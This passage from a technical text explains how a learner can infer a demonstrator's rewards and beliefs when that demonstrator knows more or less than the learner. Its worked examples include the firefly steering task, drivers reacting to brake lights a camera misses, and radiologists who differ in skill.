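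Other recent methods don't need a model of how actions change the state, because they learn directly from recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly assume the demonstrator's beliefs about those transitions are correct. A learner can infer beliefs from choices when it already knows the reward. Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players in 2025. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred how he believes the direction of his serve affects his chance of winning it.

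## Steering to a vanished target: beliefs the learner cannot observe

The researchers who studied tennis serves assumed that they knew what the server wanted, so they had to infer only his beliefs. In the firefly task, a neuroscience experiment, the learner has to infer both what the demonstrator wants and what the demonstrator believes. The demonstrator, a monkey or a person, looks at a virtual plain and uses a joystick to control forward speed and turning. A target, the "firefly", flashes briefly at a random place on the ground. The demonstrator has to steer to where it was, and earns a reward for stopping close enough.

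The plain has no landmarks. The specks on its surface last only a moment, so they show how fast the ground is going by but can't mark a position. The demonstrator has to estimate its speed from this optic flow and add up the estimates as it goes, which psychologists call path integration.

The learner here is the experimenter, who has a record of every true position and joystick movement, and so knows more about the world than the demonstrator does. But the record doesn't contain the demonstrator's percepts, which are its noisy impressions of its own speed, or its belief about where the firefly is, so the learner can't see the demonstrator's mistakes.

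### Rational under false assumptions

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, proposed a way to infer rewards and beliefs together. They model the demonstrator as doing the best it can under its own, possibly false, assumptions about the world. The parameters θ now include those assumptions as well as the rewards and costs.

They tested the idea on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and vanishes again at random. The box shows one of five colours, and redder colours mean that food is more likely. The animal can push a button to open a box, walk between the boxes, or rest. Its belief about a box is the probability that there is food inside. At each step it first allows for the passage of time:

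predicted belief = belief × (1 − chance that food vanishes) + (1 − belief) × chance that food appears

It then multiplies the odds of food by P(colour | food) / P(colour | no food), which is Bayes' rule.

In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and vanishes with probability 0.05, but the simulated animal assumes 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose it has just emptied the box, so it believes the probability of food is zero. Ignoring the colours, the true probability of food is 0.27 after two steps and 0.37 after three, but the animal thinks it is 0.34 after two. Food gives the animal a reward of 1, and pushing the button gives it a penalty of 0.3. If it considered only the next push, it would open the box after two steps, whereas an animal with the right rates would wait for a third. A learner that assumed the animal knew the right rates would conclude that its penalty for pushing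 the button is less than 0.27.

The animal also plans ahead. Its state for planning is its belief b, so the value of an action is

Q(b, a) = expected reward given b + γ × the expected value of the best action at the next belief

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The expectation runs over the colours that the animal thinks it may see next. If the animal always took the best action, small changes in θ would usually leave its choices the same, and a hill-climbing search would have no slope to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore use softmax choice and fit its randomness along with everything else.

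### Fitting beliefs with expectation-maximization

In this version the learner sees the colours as well as the actions, and only the belief is hidden. Wu and colleagues divide each belief into a limited number of levels and let it drift at random between neighbouring ones. The beliefs then form a hidden Markov chain, as the mice's goals did, and Wu and colleagues fit it with EM in much the same way.

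Seeing the colours is a big help. It amounts to assuming that most of the animal's uncertainty comes from ambiguous cues in the world, which the experimenter can record, rather than from noise in its own senses. In the firefly task much of the noise is in the demonstrator's nervous system, where the experimenter can't record it. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to this case, and to positions and movements that vary continuously. The part of the likelihood that depends on θ is

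the sum over possible percepts of the product over t of P(percept at t | position at t, θ) × P(action at t | belief at t, θ)

Each belief follows from the percepts and actions up to that time. There are infinitely many possible sequences of percepts, so the E-step samples some that fit the recorded positions and actions under the current θ (Kwon and colleagues used 50). The M-step then adjusts θ to raise the average log-probability of the samples. The learner should recalculate the beliefs from the sampled percepts whenever θ changes, because a demonstrator with different assumptions would have formed different beliefs from the same percepts.

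Kwon and colleagues represent a belief as a bell curve, with a best guess and a spread, and update it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. They train one neural network that takes a belief and a value of θ and returns a joystick movement. This avoids solving the planning problem again for every trial θ, which Rust's method required. They draw a new θ for each practice run, so the network learns how a family of demonstrators would behave, each acting optimally for a different imagined world.

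They tested the method on a simulated demonstrator whose θ they knew. With 500 fireflies and between 5 and 15 time steps for each, the estimates closely matched the true values. More data made the likelihood smoother and moved its peak closer to the true θ. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), an earlier version, reports similarly close estimates in a simpler task with movement along a line, and finds that the inferred beliefs closely followed those of the simulated demonstrator.

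Five hundred fireflies is a realistic number, since real subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. But the simulated demonstrators came from the family that the learner was searching, so the tests show only that the search works when the model is right. At least one of the model's assumptions might not hold for a monkey. The model assumes that the demonstrator knows how noisy its percepts are, so it uses a single noise level for both the actual noise and the demonstrator's estimate of it. A monkey that trusted its eyes too much would underestimate the noise, and the fit would have to account for the difference with some other parameter, perhaps a cost.

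### Mistaken about speed, or saving effort?

Suppose a firefly flashes 10 metres away and the demonstrator stops after travelling 8. It may think it has arrived because it overestimates its speed by 25 per cent, or it may know where it is and stop early to save effort. Stopping early is the best choice if the penalty is the square of the miss in metres plus 4 for each metre travelled. The total penalty after x metres is then (10 − x)² + 4x, which is lowest at x = 8.

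Other distances help only if the learner already knows the form of the cost function. The table adds a third demonstrator, whose effort cost is x²/4 for a trip of x metres. The last row assumes that effort depends on time at the joystick and that the mistaken demonstrator judges its speed from optic flow.

| Where the demonstrator stops | Overestimates speed by 25% | Effort costs 4 per metre | Effort costs x²/4 |
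|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly at 10 metres | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Firefly at 20 metres | 16 m | 18 m | 16 m |
| Firefly at 10 metres, joystick twice as fast | 8 m | 9 m | 9.4 m |

The first and third demonstrators stop at the same place for every firefly, so varying the distance would not distinguish them, but changing the joystick does. The distinction matters for helping the demonstrator, because a speedometer would correct the first one's error and make no difference to the other two.

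Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, asked people to steer to remembered targets and found that they generally overshot them and turned too much. A preference for less effort can't explain this on its own, since going further takes more effort.

The researchers compared two explanations, both involving false beliefs. In the first, people expect to be moving slowly and combine this expectation with what they see, so they underestimate their speed. If they weight what they see at 0.8 and an expected speed of zero at 0.2, they will travel 12.5 metres before believing they have reached a target 10 metres away. In the second, people judge their speed correctly, but their running total of the distance covered leaks away as they travel, as if they were slowly forgetting how far they had come.

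The two explanations differ most on long trips. Someone moving at 2 metres per second, whose running total of distance leaks at 5 per cent a second, would stop after 4.2 metres when the target is 4 metres away, but after nearly 28 metres when it is 20 metres away. Underestimating speed by a fixed proportion would give the same percentage error on both trips. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues fitted both explanations within a model that maximizes expected reward, and found that the expectation of slow speeds accounted for people's errors better than the leak did.

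Their model also predicted that the error would reverse direction over long distances, which they confirmed in a further experiment. People become less sure of their position the further they travel, which gives them a reason to stop early. Suppose the standard deviation of someone's uncertainty about her position is half the distance she thinks she has covered. Her chance of being inside a small reward zone is highest when she thinks she is 83 per cent of the way there. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of the distance, that chance is highest at 99 per cent. If she also underestimates her speed by 10 per cent, she will stop about 8 per cent short in the first case and go about 10 per cent too far in the second.

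An analyst who saw only the long trips might well have concluded that people were saving effort. The confirmed prediction is good evidence for the researchers' model, because a leak would make people overshoot more as distance increased. It is weaker evidence against the effort explanation, which was not one of the two they compared. A desire to save effort could contribute to stopping short on long trips even if it can't explain overshooting on short ones.

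Evidence from walking also favours misjudged speed over a leak. *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* estimates how much each source of error contributed as people tracked their position while walking. Accumulating noise contributed most, at 50 to 55 per cent, followed by a consistent error in judging speed, at 25 to 26 per cent, while the leak contributed less than 3 per cent. But the answer may depend on what people are looking at. *Visual perception of travel distance for self-motion through crowds* finds that a leaky model describes people's distance estimates when they move among walking figures. According to *Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion*, the standard leaky model also needs a term for speed.

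### How people infer each other's beliefs

People make joint inferences about beliefs and desires every day. Suppose a woman walks past a bakery to the corner of a square, where there may be a fish stall. Her favourite food is worth 10 to her and the other 4, and the walk to the corner and back costs 2. Under softmax choice, the probability that she walks to the corner depends on both what she likes and what she expects:

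| | Thinks the stall is 90% likely to be there | Thinks it is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers fish | 97% | 20% |
| Prefers bread | 12% | 12% |

If the four combinations were equally likely at first, a watcher who sees her walk to the corner should think it 83 per cent likely that she prefers fish and 77 per cent likely that she expected to find the stall. If she then turns back and buys bread, the watcher can also guess, without seeing the square, that the stall wasn't there. A watcher who assumed she knew the square was empty would learn nothing about her taste from the walk, because it would be equally pointless whichever food she preferred.

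Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, proposes that people reason in roughly this way. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for our understanding of other people's mental states. In his experiments, people watched agents move around simple two-dimensional scenes and judged what the agents believed and wanted. Baker modelled these judgements using a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent plans based on its beliefs, and applied Bayes' rule to infer the agent's beliefs and desires from its actions. He compared the results with people's judgements and with the predictions of alternative models. He reports that the Bayesian models predicted people's judgements very accurately across his three sets of experiments, which also covered simple goals and chasing and fleeing.

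The mathematics of Baker's model is close to that of inverse rational control, but the evidence supports a different conclusion. Baker's model is right if it predicts what the watcher thinks, even when the watcher is wrong about the agent. He says he doesn't assume people always act rationally, only that we tend to expect it of others. Inverse rational control needs the demonstrator to be rational given its own assumptions. People readily explain each other's behaviour as rational, but that doesn't show that a monkey using a joystick is rational in this sense.

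### Can a false belief explain anything?

Wherever the demonstrator in the firefly task stops, some belief makes stopping there the best choice. If the firefly is 10 metres away and the demonstrator stops after x metres, its stop is explained if it believed it was moving at 10/x times its actual speed. A learner that could assign the demonstrator a new belief on every trial would therefore fit any record perfectly, but it couldn't predict where the demonstrator would stop on new trials.

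Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that a demonstrator's behaviour reveals nothing useful about what it wants or believes without some assumptions about how it plans. They recommend fixing some parts of the model and learning the rest, and their own method lets the learner infer biased ways of updating beliefs as well as costs. Inverse rational control fixes more than this. The demonstrator has to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule or a close approximation, and one θ has to account for hundreds of trials. These restrictions prevent the learner from explaining every miss differently, but they can't guarantee that the best θ is the right one. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Xaq Pitkow, who helped develop the method, describes it as comparing an animal with a family of artificial agents to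 find the best match, but one of them will match best even if the animal's real reasons are outside the family.

Experiments that change the feedback provide a stronger check. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* describes three such changes, which the researchers made with both macaques and people. They added unexpected optic flow that pushed the demonstrators off course, changed how far the joystick moved them, and varied the density of the specks on the ground. Both species turned out to rely heavily on optic flow. The researchers also modelled the duration of each trip as

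log(duration) = w₁ × log(distance to target) + w₂ × log(speed)

Someone who adds up speed correctly has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who holds the joystick for a time that depends only on distance has a w₂ of zero. Someone who always misjudges speed by the same proportion multiplies every duration by a constant, so this tests whether people use speed rather than how accurately they judge it.

Even when feedback changes, a false belief isn't always the only explanation for a person's errors. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, the joystick sometimes controlled speed and sometimes acceleration, and people failed to adapt fully to the changes. A biased estimate of how the joystick worked explains this well. But a person who simply let go of the joystick at a fixed distance from the target would also stop in the wrong place when the control changed,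 even with no belief about how it worked. Errors can also arise between perceiving and responding. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* reports that people's errors in judging their direction of travel depend on the range of responses available to them. Earlier Bayesian models left out the step from perception to response, so researchers using them could mistake an error in reporting for an error in perception.

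Another reply is to look for evidence of the belief in the monkey's eye movements. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* describes how a monkey's eyes follow the firefly while it is visible, then keep moving along roughly the right path after it vanishes, with errors that grow over time. Where the monkey is looking could help to separate the two explanations for stopping short. A monkey that thinks it has arrived should be looking at the ground beneath it, while one that is saving effort should be looking 2 metres ahead.

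Brain recordings may provide a similar check. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) uses inverse rational control to infer beliefs that researchers can then compare with neural activity. It tested this on an artificial neural network that had learned a foraging task. According to Pitkow, the researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour, then identified the activity inside it that carried them. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, he argues that researchers can be confident when the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations change in parallel. In macaques, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues found that a region towards the back of the brain tracks hidden quantities that matter for the task (*Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, 2023). This makes it more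 plausible that monkeys have the kind of belief the method assumes, but it doesn't show that the method has inferred the right costs, since a monkey with an accurate belief about the firefly may still stop early to save effort.

The learner can also test its explanation in conditions it didn't use for fitting. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, a newer study of three freely moving macaques, shows how to create such conditions in a foraging task. The researchers varied the timing of rewards and the reliability of the cues independently, and concluded that the animals' choices depended jointly on time, uncertainty and the cost of acting. A learner could fit θ under one setting and predict choices under another. The cost of pushing a button should stay the same when only the reliability of the cues changes, so if the best-fitting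 cost changes, the learner has probably mistaken part of the animal's belief for a cost.

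## Drivers who see brake lights the camera misses

Unlike the monkeys in the firefly task, who knew less about the world than the experimenters did, highway drivers usually know more than a camera above them can record. Researchers have filmed highway traffic from drones, and machines can learn to drive from the recordings. The film shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which drivers watch closely.

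Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, lets a machine learn from such a film without inferring a reward. The learner estimates how often drivers take each action in each recorded situation, then acts with the same frequencies. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show that this can fail even with perfect drivers and unlimited film. In their example, the traffic situation and the tail light of the car in front each have a value of 0 or 1, and the driver should accelerate only when the two values match. The driver sees both and is always right, but the camera misses the light. Because the light is on half the time in either situation, the film shows drivers accelerating half the time whatever the traffic is like. A learner that copies this is right half the time, and no other rule based on the film does better.

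The light is a confounder, an unobserved factor that affects both the driver's action and how well the action turns out.

### When the film is enough

Zhang and colleagues give a test for whether a learner that copies the driver can match the driver's performance. The test uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The learner deletes the arrows that leave the action and looks for paths that still connect the action to the outcome. It then checks whether it can block all of them by accounting for things it can see before it acts.

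In the diagram for the drone film, the tail light has one arrow to the driver's action and another to the outcome, since accelerating towards a braking car is dangerous. This leaves the path

action ← tail light → outcome

and the learner can't block it, because the film doesn't show the light. The diagram fails the test. If we remove the arrow from the light to the outcome, the diagram passes. The driver still reacts to the light, but it now matters no more than an advert by the roadside would. The remaining paths all run through the cars' positions and speeds, which the film does show, so the learner can copy how often drivers accelerate at each combination of these.

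Zhang and colleagues prove that the test is exact. If a diagram passes, copying matches the driver's performance in every world that fits the diagram. If it fails, no method is guaranteed to match him based on the diagram alone. When the diagram passes, the learner can match the driver without knowing his reward.

Using more of the film can make a copier worse. Suppose a car in the left lane brakes if it sees the tail light or if the weather is bad, and each is true half the time. Our driver brakes only for the light, so he brakes half the time in any weather. He brakes two thirds of the time when the left car brakes, and never when it doesn't. A copier that uses the left car as a cue will brake two thirds of the time in bad weather, when the road is slippery, and one third of the time in good weather. Its braking depends on the weather, although the driver's does not.

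Zhang and colleagues tested a case like this using drone recordings. They measured how far each learner's distribution of outcomes was from the driver's by summing the absolute differences in probability. The distance was 0.0018 for a learner that ignored the left car and 0.2937 for one that used everything it could see.

A learner whose diagram fails may still succeed by using the actual frequencies on the film. Suppose braking affects the outcome only through the gap between the cars a few seconds later, and the film shows that the gap is safe 80 per cent of the time. If the learner can work out that braking produces a safe gap 90 per cent of the time and not braking 50 per cent, it can match the driver's 80 per cent by braking 75 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8). The driver may have braked less often than that, at better moments. In a test of this approach, the distance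 from the expert's outcomes was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for plain copying.

A missing variable can also matter in some situations but not others. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), the missing variable is the speed limit. Drivers in heavy traffic ignore the limit when choosing their speed, so a learner can copy them just as well without knowing it. On other roads, the learner might crash on a bend or hold up the traffic behind it.

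The weak point of this approach is the causal diagram. The film doesn't record outcomes, so it would look the same whether or not the tail light affected them. Someone who knows enough about driving has to decide whether the diagram needs an arrow from the tail light to the outcome.

### Learning a reward against the worst case

A copier that passes the test does as well as the driver, but no better. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to learners that use a reward. These learners could do better than a mediocre driver.

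Ruan and colleagues begin with a driver who accelerates at random and is right half the time. An IRL learner that watches him learns to act correctly every time. But they restrict the learner to rewards of the form αx + βz − γxz, where x is 1 if the driver accelerates, z is the traffic situation and α lies between 0 and γ. Accelerating then adds α when z is 0 and α − γ, a negative amount, when z is 1. Every allowed reward therefore favors accelerating only when z is 0, so the learner could have acted correctly without watching the driver.

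The second example has a confounder. The right action is to accelerate exactly when another car sounds its horn, which the driver can hear but the drone can't. Because the driver is always right, the average reward is the same for every combination of traffic and action on the film. A learner that infers a reward based only on what the film shows therefore rates all actions as equally good, and is right half the time. This driver seems not to care what he does, whereas the driver in an earlier section, who had heard the traffic report, seemed to like delay.

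The remedy of Ruan and colleagues is to prepare for the worst. The learner considers every causal model that fits both the diagram and the film, and chooses the policy π that solves

minimize over π: the maximum over models of (driver's expected reward − expected reward of π)

If the answer is zero or less, the policy does at least as well as the driver in all of those models. Suppose the driver scores 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for progress, and the reward is some weighted average of the two. One policy scores 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores 0.95 and 0.4. The second would be much better if safety mattered most, but it scores 0.1 less than the driver if only progress counts. The first scores 0.1 more than the driver whatever the weights are, so the learner chooses it.

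This example depends on knowing that safety and progress are both good. The linear version of the method makes the same kind of assumption by requiring nonnegative feature weights that add up to 1. Another version allows any reward function but penalizes complicated ones. Both versions need a diagram from which the learner could calculate the value of any policy if the film had recorded the rewards. The method does not help in the horn example, where no policy based on the film is right more than half the time.

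In four simulated tests, this causal version of IRL did better than ordinary copying, ordinary IRL and copying guided by the diagram. It outperformed the expert in a small problem with five yes-or-no variables and matched the expert in one with no fixed end. The highway test used real trajectories, but the researchers wrote the reward themselves and told the learner that it was monotone, meaning that it never changes direction. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result, in which causal IRL beat the expert and causal copying equalled it, and attributes the advantage to the extra knowledge about the reward. That explanation is fair, because the method keeps a confounder from distorting what the learner already knows about the reward but can't supply that knowledge.

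In a later paper from the same group, *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods often need a causal structure that may not be available. They use partial identification, which looks for the range of answers the data allow instead of a single answer.

### Working out a fixed context from memory

Brake lights go on and off, so remembering them from a minute ago is little help. Other hidden facts stay the same for the whole trip. A machine that takes over a lorry may not have been told how heavy the load is, but it can find out the first time it brakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study hidden contexts that stay fixed through an episode. The expert knows the context from the start, but the learner has to infer it from what has happened so far. If the context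 keeps affecting what the learner observes, a learner that remembers enough of the episode should eventually be able to act as the expert would.

In practice, giving a copier a memory often makes it repeat its previous action, as engineers have seen with steering, braking and acceleration in self-driving cars. In the recordings, the expert's previous action predicts the next one well because the expert knows the context, so the copier learns to rely on it. Once the copier is driving, however, the previous action is its own and may have been a guess.

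*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly predicts that any box he opens will contain the prize. If the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what an expert knew.

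A game with five levers shows how the error builds up. Ortega and colleagues' expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds of lever 3 over any other lever by 6, while the failure divides them by only 3. The model's probability that lever 3 is best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although it should have fallen to 8. The model is now more likely to pull lever 3 again, and another failed pull would double the odds again.

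The correction is to leave the model's own actions out of the evidence:

P(context | history) ∝ P(context) × the product over t of P(result at t | action at t, context)

The uncorrected version also multiplies by the expert's P(action at t | context). In statistics, an intervention is an action that somebody sets from outside, and we can learn from it about the action's effects but not its usual causes. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the uncorrected model settled on a wrong lever in two, while the corrected model was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three.

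A better expert can make the problem worse. Suppose that each pull instead produces a signal of whether the lever was right, and that this signal is correct 95 per cent of the time. A negative signal then divides the odds that the lever is right by 19. If the expert makes mistakes 40 per cent of the time, the model's own pull multiplies those odds by only 6, so it soon gives up on a bad lever. If the expert makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the pull multiplies the odds by 36, and the model becomes more confident in the lever even after a negative signal. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries of this kind in simulations with five levers. On the wrong side of a boundary, the copier was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 steps, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes.

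### What interaction repairs

The copier goes wrong because it has never seen the consequences of its own guesses. Swamy and colleagues compare it with learners that practise. In DAgger, the learner acts, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner reached. Maximum entropy IRL also counts as practice, because it compares the recorded behaviour with what the learner's own policy would produce. In the lever game, the learner that treated its actions correctly matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information.

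A more general proof covers problems where the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are not fatal. If a practising learner's errors shrink to zero, its average reward per step approaches the expert's. For a learner that only studies recordings, the guarantee depends on the sum of all its errors, including those at the start, and in some problems those early errors do keep lowering its reward.

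The evidence from harder tasks is less dramatic. Swamy and colleagues trained two simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. One robot could tell whether it was above or below the target, and the other learned the target after 200 steps. Giving the copier a memory of the last five steps lowered its reward in both tasks. The DAgger learner suffered no sharp decline, and memory eventually improved its predictions of the expert's actions. The evidence that practice prevents the harm from memory is clearer than the evidence of a gain in reward, and each result came from only four runs.

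Practice also needs a simulator or a safe place to make mistakes, and DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) points out that the expert may not be available, and that IRL can be unstable. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from recordings alone. When the learner's guess differs from the recorded action, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the guessed action may come from a different context. More recordings don't help, because they all lack the same information.

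A more recent analysis, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), allows the hidden context to change during an episode and adds disturbances that even the expert can't see. It bounds how much worse than the expert the learner can perform, and derives the theoretical results of Swamy and colleagues as a special case. But however much the learner remembers, it still can't detect a tail light that affects nothing the camera records.

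### An expert who never needs to look

When a learner can't get the information a driver has, copying him can serve his aims poorly. Suppose the car in front has its brake lights on 20 per cent of the time. Failing to slow down when they are on has a penalty of 10, and slowing down when they are off has a penalty of 1. The driver sees the lights and incurs neither. A copier that can't see them slows down at random 20 per cent of the time, for an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.76. An agent that knew the penalties would always slow down, which matches the driver's behaviour less often but lowers the average penalty to 0.8.

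The gap is wider when the agent could find out what the driver knows. Suppose a depot has two gates, and only one is open on any day. Arriving at the open gate earns a reward of 10, while arriving at the closed one earns nothing and ends the trip. The dispatcher tells the driver by radio which gate to use. A notice board also shows which gate is open, but the detour to read it reduces the reward by 1. The driver never reads the board, so an agent that copies the driver but has no radio doesn't read it either, and picks a gate at random. It earns 5 on average, while an agent with the correct reward would read the board and earn 9.

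Asking the driver questions does not fix this, because he would answer "north" or "south" and never "go and read the board". Interaction can stop a copier from relying on its own guesses, but it can't teach the copier to look when the expert has no reason to recommend it.

IRL helps only if the learner knows about the radio. If it doesn't, and the record omits which gate was open, the driver seems to be choosing between a guess worth 5 and a detour worth 10 minus its cost. Since he never takes the detour, the learner infers that the cost is at least 5. It concludes that he dislikes stopping at notice boards, when in fact he already has the information, and an agent with this reward would also drive past. If the learner does know about the radio, it sees that his behaviour is no evidence of the cost, because an informed driver would skip the board however small the cost was. The learner then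 has to infer the cost from other behaviour, such as how he trades minutes against other things on other trips.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the loss in performance from copying a better-informed teacher the imitation gap. Its method, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the learner imitates the teacher and how much it learns from rewards. The study tested it on thirteen tasks, using more than 6 billion training steps. Most of the tasks involved navigation, where a program that easily computes the shortest path can act as the teacher, so the result may not carry over to language or to robots that handle objects.

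In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study experts whose extra information lets them earn more than any learner could without it, like the driver with the radio. They identify conditions under which the expert's advice alone is enough to find the learner's best policy. The depot example doesn't meet these conditions, because the learner's best policy includes a stop that the expert never advises. For such cases they propose ELF Distillation, which also uses rewards from the environment, and report that it beat several strong alternatives in simulated grid worlds and video-game scenes.

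Both methods receive the true reward during training. They support the claim that a learner needs more than a well-informed teacher's example, but they don't test whether a reward inferred from that example would be good enough. In the depot, such a reward might not be good enough, because the demonstrations lack the one number that determines whether to look.

Another solution is to change what the expert knows. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hide some information about a task from the human demonstrator, who then has to explore to complete it. A program that copies these demonstrations can copy the exploration too. They report that, in robotic manipulation and video games, copying these demonstrators generalizes better than copying fully informed experts. At the depot, switching off the radio would lower the driver's earnings from 10 to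 9, but he would start reading the board. A copier would learn to stop at the board, and a learner inferring his reward would discover that the detour costs him less than 5.

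## Radiologists who differ in skill: telling information from preference

Much private information is a matter of degree, unlike a dispatcher's message, which either reaches a driver or doesn't. One radiologist can see more than another in the same X-ray. An analyst who observes only their decisions can easily mistake this difference in skill for a difference in values.

Suppose two doctors, Ames and Boyd, read scans for a disease that one patient in ten has. Both consider a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, so they should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above one in six. At exactly one in six, a 1/6 chance of a miss is as bad as a 5/6 chance of a false alarm. Ames reads 95 per cent of scans correctly and Boyd 75 per cent, among ill and healthy patients alike.

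| Share of all patients | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and diagnosed | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Healthy but diagnosed | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Ill but missed | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Healthy and cleared | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| All diagnosed | 14% | 30% |

When a scan looks bad to Ames, the patient has a 68 per cent chance of being ill, and when it looks clear, the chance is 0.6 per cent. For Boyd, the figures are 25 and 3.6 per cent. The one-in-six threshold for diagnosing lies between each doctor's two figures, so each is right to diagnose exactly the patients whose scans look bad to them.

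Now suppose a learner sees only how often each doctor diagnoses the disease, and assumes that Boyd reads scans as well as Ames does. With Ames's skill, Boyd could reach 30 per cent only by diagnosing every patient whose scan does not look clear and 19 per cent of those whose scans do. Patients with clear-looking scans have only a 0.6 per cent chance of being ill, so she would be willing to diagnose some of them only if she thought a miss was 171 times as bad as a false alarm, and the learner concludes that she does.

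A hospital that believed this might order Boyd to diagnose no more patients than Ames does. She would have to clear more than half of the patients whose scans look bad to her, and her misses would rise from 2.5 to 6.5 per hundred patients. If we count each miss as five false alarms, her total errors per hundred patients would rise from the equivalent of 35 false alarms to 43. Training her to read scans as well as Ames would reduce the total to 7.

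### More diagnoses and more misses

The learner could have avoided the mistake by checking how many cases each doctor missed. Two doctors with the same skill rank patients in the same order, from most to least suspicious, and differ only in how suspicious a patient must look before they diagnose. The one who diagnoses more patients therefore diagnoses everyone the other does, so she can't miss more cases. Her misses fall by between zero and one for each extra diagnosis. Boyd makes 16 more diagnoses per hundred patients than Ames but misses two more cases, which a difference in preferences alone could not produce.

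If a doctor makes two fewer diagnoses than a colleague and misses three more cases, she must be less skilled, because making two fewer diagnoses can add at most two missed cases. But if she makes two fewer diagnoses and misses one more case, she may be less skilled or just less worried about missing cases.

The comparison works only if the doctors see similar patients. On a ward where 28 per cent of patients had the disease, Ames would diagnose it in 30 per cent of all patients and miss it in 1.4 per cent. Both rates are higher than her usual ones, although her skill and preferences are the same.

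Low skill can also lead to fewer diagnoses. A doctor who read only 60 per cent of scans correctly would give even a patient with a bad-looking scan just a 14 per cent chance of being ill. If she counted a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, she would diagnose nobody.

### Pneumonia in veterans' hospitals

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, developed a framework for separating skill from preference and applied it to radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Their 2021 working paper describes the data, 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. They counted a case as missed if the patient left without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within 10 days. They couldn't count false alarms because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once she has taken antibiotics.

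Emergency departments typically send each X-ray to the next available radiologist, so the assignment of patients to radiologists is close to random after controlling for the place and time of the visit. Chan and colleagues checked this using 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether her radiologist had a high diagnosis rate. Some small imbalances remained, so they repeated the analysis using only the 44 of their 104 sites where patients' ages were evenly spread among radiologists.

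Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise her chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 per cent. Miss rates rise from 0.2 per cent at the 10th percentile to 1.8 per cent at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, with about 29 extra misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. At the 44 sites with balanced ages there were about 34, so the pattern was, if anything, stronger where assignment looked most random. It also held under all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics that the researchers tried as controls. This is strong evidence that the radiologists differed in skill, and the evidence depends on near-random assignment rather than on any particular model of how a radiologist reads an X-ray.

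Measuring how much they differed does require such a model. Chan and colleagues assume that patients' conditions follow a bell curve, and that those beyond a cutoff ν̄ have pneumonia. The radiologist gets a noisy impression of the patient's condition. Her skill, α, is the correlation between the impression and the truth, and β is how many times as bad she considers a miss as a false alarm. She diagnoses pneumonia when her impression is above

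τ = (ν̄ − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))) / α

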